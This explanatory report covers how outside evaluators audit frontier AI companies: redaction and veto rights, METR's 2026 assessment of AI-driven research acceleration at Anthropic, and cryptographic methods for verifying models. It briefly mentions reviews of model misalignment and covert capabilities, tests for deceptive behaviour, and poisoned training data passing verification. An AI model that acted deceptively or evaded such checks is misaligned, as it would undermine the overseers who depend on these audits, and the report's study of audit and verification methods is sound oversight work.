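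A publication veto lets the company block the report. The company might never need to use it, because an auditor who knows the whole report could be blocked has a reason to soften the finding about older patients to get the rest published.

A redaction right lets the company remove specified information. If the right covers everything that isn't public, the company could remove the result for patients over 80 as confidential performance data and leave the overall pass. This might be worse for those patients than a veto, because they would see a genuine auditor's report that appears to clear the program. Limiting the right to listed subjects, such as source code, would prevent this unless the company could also decide what counted as source code.

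An auditor with the right to disclose redactions can at least tell readers that something is missing. It may also have the right to say whether its conclusions rest on the missing material. These rights are useful because companies redact for both innocent and bad reasons, and readers need help telling them apart.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 audit reports contain a damaging finding, and that the companies always cut it. They also cut genuine trade secrets from 280 of the other 700. If the auditors can't mention the cuts, readers can't tell the 1,000 reports apart, and 30% of them are missing a damaging finding. If the auditors can say which reports have cuts, readers know that 420 reports are complete. Of the other 580, 300 (52%) are missing a damaging finding.

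Now suppose the auditors can also say whether their conclusions rest on the missing material. The conclusions do in all 300 reports that withhold damaging findings, but in only 70, or a quarter, of those that withhold trade secrets. Readers can stop worrying about the other 210, which leaves 370 reports, 81% of which omit a damaging finding. Readers have learned a good deal about where the problems are without any company having to reveal a trade secret.

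The companies in this example can remove the auditor's findings. A contract can instead protect the auditor's conclusions and let the company remove only the evidence behind them. Readers then have to trust the auditor's judgment as well as its honesty, which Cotra considers too much to ask when the science is unsettled.

### What METR accepted in early 2026

METR used to have to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval, but no company had the right to approve its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In the pilot behind the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A week before publishing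 the public report, METR sent each company a draft, and it made minor edits in response to comments.

METR disclosed that the companies kept other powers. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth read its private report and left. As in Dye's model, they can infer little from the absence of an announcement.

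Each company could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR also wrote that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this had influenced its decisions. It objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and some of these choices are ordinary good editing. But a better contract would only partly solve the problem, because an evaluator with full rights to publish might still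 hold back if it hoped to be invited back.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) called for companies to slow improvements in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. To make any such commitments verifiable, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company was following its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training. He said Anthropic would do this immediately, whatever its competitors did, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

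His precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection to the comparison is fair, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for writing a harsh report. It is a weaker reason to expect nothing from embedded evaluators, because a company that expelled them after promising permanent access would have to explain itself in public.

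Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged employee-level access on September 12. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The groups likely to do this work soon published their conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter of September 18 from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They wanted evaluators to have:

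- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors;
- a direct line to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish their results;
- protection from retaliation;
- colleagues from other organizations, with different specialties and points of view, in each company.

The forum's members would benefit from these conditions, but the conditions also address real weaknesses in the earlier arrangements. For example, an evaluator who can speak to the board can take an important finding there if managers insist on cutting it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published the same day to announce Accenture as one of its evaluators, conceded that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

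The negotiations became public on October 13. According to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, more than three weeks after the pledges, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

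Each company disputed only part of the story. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its work, since evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It reserves the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers about any large cuts.

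Anthropic may have good reason to check a newcomer's work, because someone unfamiliar with a model can easily misread a test. But it could correct any mistakes by sending comments, as the four companies did in METR's pilot. A right of approval goes further than commenting and is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control".

On October 14, METR published its approach to working with AI companies. It applied that approach the following month in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For that review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. In the pilot, METR had mentioned only the redactions it thought were highly relevant. Under the new terms, readers can also learn about redactions METR considers unimportant.

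Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, desks and internal tool access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what falls within those categories. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) states in its headline that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators. This is true of their conclusions, though redactions could still keep some of the supporting evidence from the public.

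The terms had changed considerably within a year:

| Arrangement | Could the company block the report? | What could it remove? | Could readers learn about the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain METR reports before the 2026 pilot | Yes | Anything it would not approve | Only with the company's approval |
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | No, but it could withdraw unannounced before approving any disclosures | Any non-public information about itself | Only if METR thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
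| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Information in predefined categories, as judged by Anthropic | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
| New evaluators at Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes, while they learn how its models work | Anything it would not approve | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Evaluators at OpenAI, by its own account in October 2026 | No | Secret details | Yes, if the cuts are large |

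It is unclear how much the predefined categories limit Anthropic. METR wrote in November that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from its review. Either the categories cover nearly everything the public doesn't already know, or that review ran under different terms. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the list of categories.

Both announcements came within two days of the Reuters story, but the story alone may not explain the better terms, because Anthropic's position seems to have shifted by October 8, before it ran. The evaluators' bargaining, the September letter and the public pledges probably all contributed. Companies may also have known that reporters were asking questions, so the prospect of coverage could have influenced them before the story ran.

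OpenAI took another month to announce its own program. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR and two other research groups, Goodfire and Transluce, as the company's first embedded assessors. The program's protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, publication, and responsible disclosure periods, which usually give a company time to fix a problem before outsiders describe it. The commitment is more limited than the September pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation.

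Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety program fell far short of the original promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot did not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found this plausible but worried that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. The six-week pilot could also be a sensible first step, and what OpenAI offers when it ends will show which it is.

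### When the secret is the evidence

The companies worry that an evaluator might publish trade secrets that help a competitor, or that one of its staff might learn them and take them to a rival. Control over reports addresses only the first worry.

Reuters' sources described two ideas for preventing leaks by staff: having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. With a colleague listening, an engineer might say less to an evaluator, and the company could learn what the evaluators planned to test. A ban on working at two companies would make it harder to compare them and stretch the small supply of qualified people.

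Evaluators can provide some of this protection themselves. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or who made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't eliminate it.

The danger of publishing secrets is a serious objection to full disclosure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Evaluators can study this material privately and give the public their evidence and conclusions. This works well when they can explain their conclusions without revealing the secrets. For example, they can publish how many prompts defeated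 a chatbot's safeguards without publishing the prompts.

The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person familiar with past dealings between companies and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether AI is speeding up a company's research so much that its safety work can't keep pace. Good evidence would include how fast the company's unreleased models are improving, how much computing power that takes, and which research tasks AI now does, all of which a rival would also want to know.

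METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Overlap of this kind also weakens auditors' right to say whether their conclusions rest on redacted material. In the example with 1,000 reports, only a quarter of the 280 reports with missing trade secrets depended on them. If all 280 did, the auditors would have to attach the same warning to every report with cuts. Readers would be back to the 52% figure, the same as if they knew only that the company had removed something. The right is therefore least useful for questions where secrecy and risk overlap most.

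Anthropic defended its redactions by saying they removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger defense than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because if AI companies are already moving too fast, as Amodei argues, publishing one company's methods could make the problem worse by helping the others catch up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more in a particular case.

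Companies do sometimes publish information of this kind. After announcing its pilot, OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. This suggests that "training information" is too broad a category to keep entirely secret. It doesn't prove that Anthropic should have published what it redacted, since some facts about training are more useful to a rival than others.

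An evaluator can often publish a less precise version of a sensitive fact. It might say that research is moving two to three times as fast as a year earlier, without explaining how the company did it. It might also publish the details after a year, when they would be less useful to rivals but also to the public. Where neither option works, someone has to decide whether the public's need for the evidence outweighs the harm of releasing it. Under the October terms, Anthropic decides whether a fact falls within a protected category, even when the fact embarrasses the company. A neutral referee who had signed the same confidentiality agreement could make that decision without revealing the secret to anyone else.

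## What did the public learn from METR's review inside Anthropic?

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This speedup matters because a company whose models help build their successors could improve them faster than anyone can check that they are safe. Outsiders can't measure it by testing products, since the newest models run only inside the company. METR saw much of the relevant material and stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence.

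### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review ran from August 12 to October 29, starting a month before Amodei publicly promised embedded evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time, or about six months' work for one person. METR held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, headcount and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

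Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. It therefore had a good deal of outside-the-box access, but less access to the newest models than a paying customer has to a public one. Records and interviews are probably the better evidence on how fast research is moving, but METR had to take the unreleased models' benchmark scores from Anthropic and would have had trouble noticing errors in them.

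Anthropic also narrowed the review's scope midway by dropping a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The public knows this only because METR disclosed it. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question, so there was no finding to suppress. Anthropic may have had a practical reason for dropping the check, though it might also have expected an embarrassing answer.

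METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that can be graded. METR would not have been surprised if the pace had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. At 1.3 times, a year brings the progress that used to take about 16 months, and at 3 times it brings three years' worth.

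The main public evidence is a calculation using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of successive Anthropic models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. It dated unreleased models by the day each became available to most Anthropic employees.

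| Analysis | Growth in scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Although the whole confidence interval lies well above 1, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also has no natural unit. Whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large as a rise from 140 to 150 depends on how the analyst assumes task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

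METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also warned that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive. It added that Anthropic's models now score so high on many benchmarks that the tests can barely measure further improvement.

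Someone with only the index would be right to think that Anthropic had probably sped up, but would have little reason to prefer a figure of 2 over 1.5. METR's own judgment also drew on evidence that readers can't see.

Still, the published scores of unreleased models were new and useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models make a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic's system cards had already given estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. Unlike those estimates, METR's came from outsiders who had seen the company's data.

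### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra unit, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 units a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

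Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Engineers who set up experiments 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the results.

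Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much can depend on the headline number. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not read the unredacted version. In her model, capabilities grow because companies train with more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four, and computing power still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three.

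Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and this computing power stays on its old path, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labor, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra also considers other splits, allows for good ideas getting harder to find, and suggests that AI may be making researchers about ten times as productive. She thought this estimate matched the polls surprisingly well, but the match is weak confirmation given how the polls worked.

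The same arithmetic, without the allowance for harder ideas, gives a labor gain of about 2.6 times if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 25 times if it is three times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by either speed. The public evidence is therefore not precise enough to show whether AI is a helpful tool at Anthropic or is already doing the work of a vastly larger staff.

### What Anthropic removed

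METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The list is limited because METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

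Cotra and Mowshowitz each noted where the cuts fell. Together with METR's list, their comments give a fair idea of how much support readers can see for each main conclusion:

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The index and the alternative analyses | A wide range of other supporting evidence |
| AI is responsible for most of the acceleration | Staff comments and informal polls | METR's reasons for thinking so |
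| No observed bottleneck would stop further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of particular bottlenecks |

The last row has the largest gap. Whether progress will keep accelerating depends on possible obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Rivals would also like to know which obstacles Anthropic had run into and which it had overcome, so Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the details, that they could speed up other developers, is believable here. The public can read the conclusion on one of the most important questions in the assessment but has almost no way to check it.

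METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Cotra had argued that evidence about risk most needs to be open in such cases. The METR team had seen all of the evidence and was still not unanimous on the main conclusion, so publishing the rest might not settle the matter for outsiders either.

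Anthropic's interests don't reveal which way the redactions slant the public picture, because the company had reasons to welcome an impression of either fast or slow progress. Evidence of very fast progress might alarm regulators, but it might also attract investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, and it would support Amodei's call to slow the industry down. A skeptic therefore can't dismiss the finding as what Anthropic wanted readers to hear, or assume it is true because it looks like a damaging admission. METR had its own reason for restraint, and acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

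### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's work also revealed a discrepancy in a document Anthropic had published nearly three months earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported on August 14 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems, according to the company's new risk report. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

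METR read the private version, in which, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

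The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic believed the true figure was probably below 2. But a reader in August could reasonably have pictured 1.3 or 1.5. A triage company that announces it has met its overall accuracy target misleads patients in a similar way, with a true statement that leaves out what they would most want to know. Trade secrecy is a weak excuse for the omission. By November Anthropic was willing to let METR publish the 1.97 figure, and in August it could have written "close to 2, and possibly above it" without explaining any of its methods.

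The number 2 has a formal role in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the policy's recent changes. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. Readers therefore learned from "Not yet by a factor of 2" both how fast the research was going and that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

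In its companion review of this part of the risk report, also published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already had. She may be right, but METR measured the speed-up against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was slow for part of that period, twice the average pace could be less than twice the fastest sustained rate.

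An earlier review shows what readers can learn when METR is able to explain its disagreement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

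METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Readers could follow most of that reasoning and judge whether it was good enough. The February dispute was about a weak argument, whose flaws METR could explain in public. By November, the dispute was about how to interpret internal measurements, and METR could describe its disagreement with Anthropic only in outline.

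### A review that Anthropic could have blocked

Two weeks before the November assessment, METR published a review with no redactions, under a contract that gave Anthropic far more power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of the August report. That section covers the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes in important work. Its argument depends on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

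Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company, mainly to wording and clarity, but changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers began before Anthropic announced its new terms for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

Readers have the complete text of the October review but not of the November assessment. However, Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They could notice a gap in the company's argument but could not check that argument against training records or question fifteen members of staff. The review probably has no redactions mainly because it contained little secret detail, rather than because Anthropic was generous.

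The veto damages this review less than it might seem to. If the reviewers wrote what they believed, their conclusions are worth the same whether or not Anthropic could have blocked them. METR's statement that no conclusion changed during Anthropic's review offers some reassurance, though the reviewers could have softened a sentence before Anthropic saw it. The larger problem, as with any veto, is that readers can't tell whether Anthropic blocked other reviews.

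A skeptic should therefore trust the November assessment more on what METR saw and the October review more on whether anything was left out of the published text, since neither contract gave readers both assurances.

### Who should see the rest?

Some of METR's caveats were lost as the finding spread. The news agency AP (2026) said in a one-sentence summary of its story that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary left out the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

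Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the withheld details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, and took METR to be implying that the hidden case was stronger than the public one. This is a natural reading, but METR described the hidden evidence as ambiguous, which is a reason not to rely on that reading. Brinsa was more critical and argued that delay is itself dangerous. If a model is already helping to build its successor, outsiders lose the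 chance to intervene in the months before the public hears about it.

Mowshowitz also urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, a suggestion he credited to the journalist Kelsey Piper. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to the company on November 27 to request the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to hand over the report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

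In a letter with the same title sent that day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He conceded there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but saw no reason why a committee couldn't read it in private. He also thought the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's main argument is much weaker against this second request. Publishing the evidence would give it to every rival, but a committee of legislators could help a competitor only by leaking it. The risk of a leak is a reason to limit who reads the report, and members of Parliament could bring an adviser if they need help interpreting measurements that METR's own staff disagreed about. Anthropic had already decided that some outsiders could see the evidence when it let METR in.

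## Can a confidential audit be verified without revealing its contents?

If Anthropic let Byrne's committee read METR's full assessment, a few legislators could check the evidence and everyone else would have to trust them. Cryptography and specialized hardware can let anyone check particular facts about a company's secrets without revealing the secrets themselves. These methods suit facts a computer can calculate, such as which model wrote a reply or how a model scored on a test. They don't help with interviews or board minutes, which can make up much of a good audit.

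### Fingerprints

A developer can begin by publishing a fingerprint of its model, called a commitment. To make one, the developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint or to recover the weights from the fingerprint.

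Suppose the triage company publishes its program's fingerprint before the audit, and the auditor calculates the fingerprint of the program it tests and prints it in the report. A hospital that runs the program on its own computers can then calculate the fingerprint of its copy and find out in minutes whether it has the audited version, even if nobody there can read the code. If the fingerprints differ, the hospital won't know whether the difference matters, because correcting a spelling mistake changes the fingerprint as completely as retraining the model.

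An auditor could also publish the fingerprint of its pass marks before testing, so that nobody could change them later unnoticed, and the fingerprint of its full report before the company redacts it. A court that obtained the full report years later could confirm that nobody had altered it. The auditor would have to add random characters to the report before fingerprinting it, because otherwise a rival could guess a short redacted passage and test the guess against the fingerprint.

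A chatbot's users cannot check the model file, because the model runs on the company's servers. They can see the published fingerprint and the chatbot's reply, but not whether the model with that fingerprint produced the reply. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. With such proof, an auditor or user could tell whether outsiders had evaluated that version or an earlier one.

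The weights are only part of what a user gets. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers can't verify a model's numerical precision, its hidden instructions or how much reasoning it does before answering. A company could change any of these after an audit without changing the weights' fingerprint, so the commitment should cover them as well.

### Proving a fact about a secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), by Kang and colleagues, applies the idea to a whole audit. In their system, ZKAudit, the developer first commits to its training data and the order in which it will be used. It trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and proves that it followed the standard training procedure. Then it runs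 the audit, which can be a calculation on the hidden data and weights, and proves that the calculation gave the stated answer. Both proofs include a fingerprint of the weights, so the developer can't train one model and audit another.

For example, a photographer might ask whether a company had trained an image classifier on her pictures. The company could compare them with its hidden training set and prove that it had not used them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists copyright checks and censorship detection among the audits that ZKAudit supports. The systems it says ZKAudit can handle are a recommendation model and MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough for a phone. Both are far smaller than a frontier model. ZKAudit also can't detect tampering with the data before the developer commits to it, so a model trained on poisoned examples could still have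 a valid proof of training.

Most research since then has focused on the narrower problem of proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. Even that was impractical for large models until recently, because generating the proof took many orders of magnitude longer than generating the reply.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve in November 2026. The company built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. With FlashProve, a provider commits to a model once and can then prove that the model produced a given reply.

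FlashProve treats the model's work on a request as a long record of arithmetic steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones. It encodes the record with the same family of error-correcting codes that lets a scratched CD play, so a single false step would change a large part of the encoded record. The provider commits to the encoded record, and a hash of that commitment determines which positions the checker inspects, so the provider can't prepare those positions and falsify the rest. Inspecting a modest number of positions will then almost certainly expose a false step. Random masking keeps the inspected positions from revealing the weights.

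The masking is essential for a secret model. *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system without masking, estimates that about 20,000 unmasked proofs would leak the weights, and so offers the system only for models whose weights are already public.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with public weights:

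| What | FlashProve's figure |
|---|---|
| Size of model | 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words |
| Committing to the model | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, in batches of 24 requests |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds without a specialized chip |
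| Computing cost | 72 to 94 times the chip time of simply running the model |

FlashProve is orders of magnitude faster than earlier open-source systems on the same model, which is a large advance. But 750 words is too short for a long document or a long task by an AI agent, and auditors of frontier models would often be most interested in those cases.

FlashProve also proves the work of a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, according to *Sable*, whereas commercial services usually use rounded decimals. Song, an independent researcher, proposes a way to prove replies from a normal commercial service without this substitution. Anthropic's team used the proof checker Lean to establish that a correct version of its protocol can't be fooled and doesn't leak. But the team warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not match, and somebody still has to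 compare them by hand.

### Fifty-nine random checks

Few companies would pay 72 times the normal cost to prove every reply, but an outsider can learn a good deal from a few replies chosen at random. Suppose a company secretly sends 5% of its requests to a cheaper model that nobody has audited. One random check has a 95% chance of landing on a genuine reply and missing the swap. Two checks both miss it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. More generally, if a fraction *p* of replies come from the wrong model, the chance that *n* checks expose at least one of them is

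1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the company swaps 5% of its replies (*p* = 0.05), 59 checks (*n* = 59) have a just over 95% chance of exposing it. That chance is almost the same whether the service has produced ten thousand replies or ten billion.

| Share of replies from the wrong model | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At FlashProve's published speeds, a company could prove 59 replies from a model like Maverick in about 11 minutes on one chip. The proofs would take up 1.1 GB, and an outsider could check them in about 20 minutes. Proving one reply in every thousand would add 7% to 9% to the company's chip time.

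A company that swapped 1% of its replies would pass all 59 checks 55% of the time, so passing them does not make it 95% likely that the company is honest.

The formula also assumes that the company can't tell in advance which replies the outsider will pick. The company should therefore commit to its replies before it learns which ones the outsider picked. FlashProve allows this because it can prove replies after the model has written them. The outsider must also choose from all the replies, because if the company keeps its own log and leaves the swapped replies out, the checks will never find them.

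Rare but targeted swaps are hard to catch. If the company sends every question about self-harm to the unaudited model, and these make up 0.1% of the total, 59 checks spread over all replies have only a 6% chance of including one. An auditor worried about a particular group of users should sample that group separately.

Finally, the formula assumes that a check always catches a swapped reply and never flags a genuine one. This is a serious problem if an auditor with a copy of the model instead reruns the request and compares the replies, which takes less computation. AI chips can give slightly different results for the same request, for instance because they add numbers in a different order. If 1% of genuine replies failed the comparison, an honest company would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 checks. Researchers are working on this. *TOPLOC*, for example, records small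 fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates a reply. Another provider can later use them to detect a changed model or prompt with a fraction of the original computation.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can attest which software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a safety test inside one when the developer won't share its model and the auditor won't share its questions:

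1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The enclave starts up with publicly known software and issues a statement of what it is running, signed with a key that belongs to the hardware maker. The developer and the auditor both check this statement.
3. The developer encrypts its model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
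4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. It signs a certificate that links the result to fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and the certificate goes into a public log.
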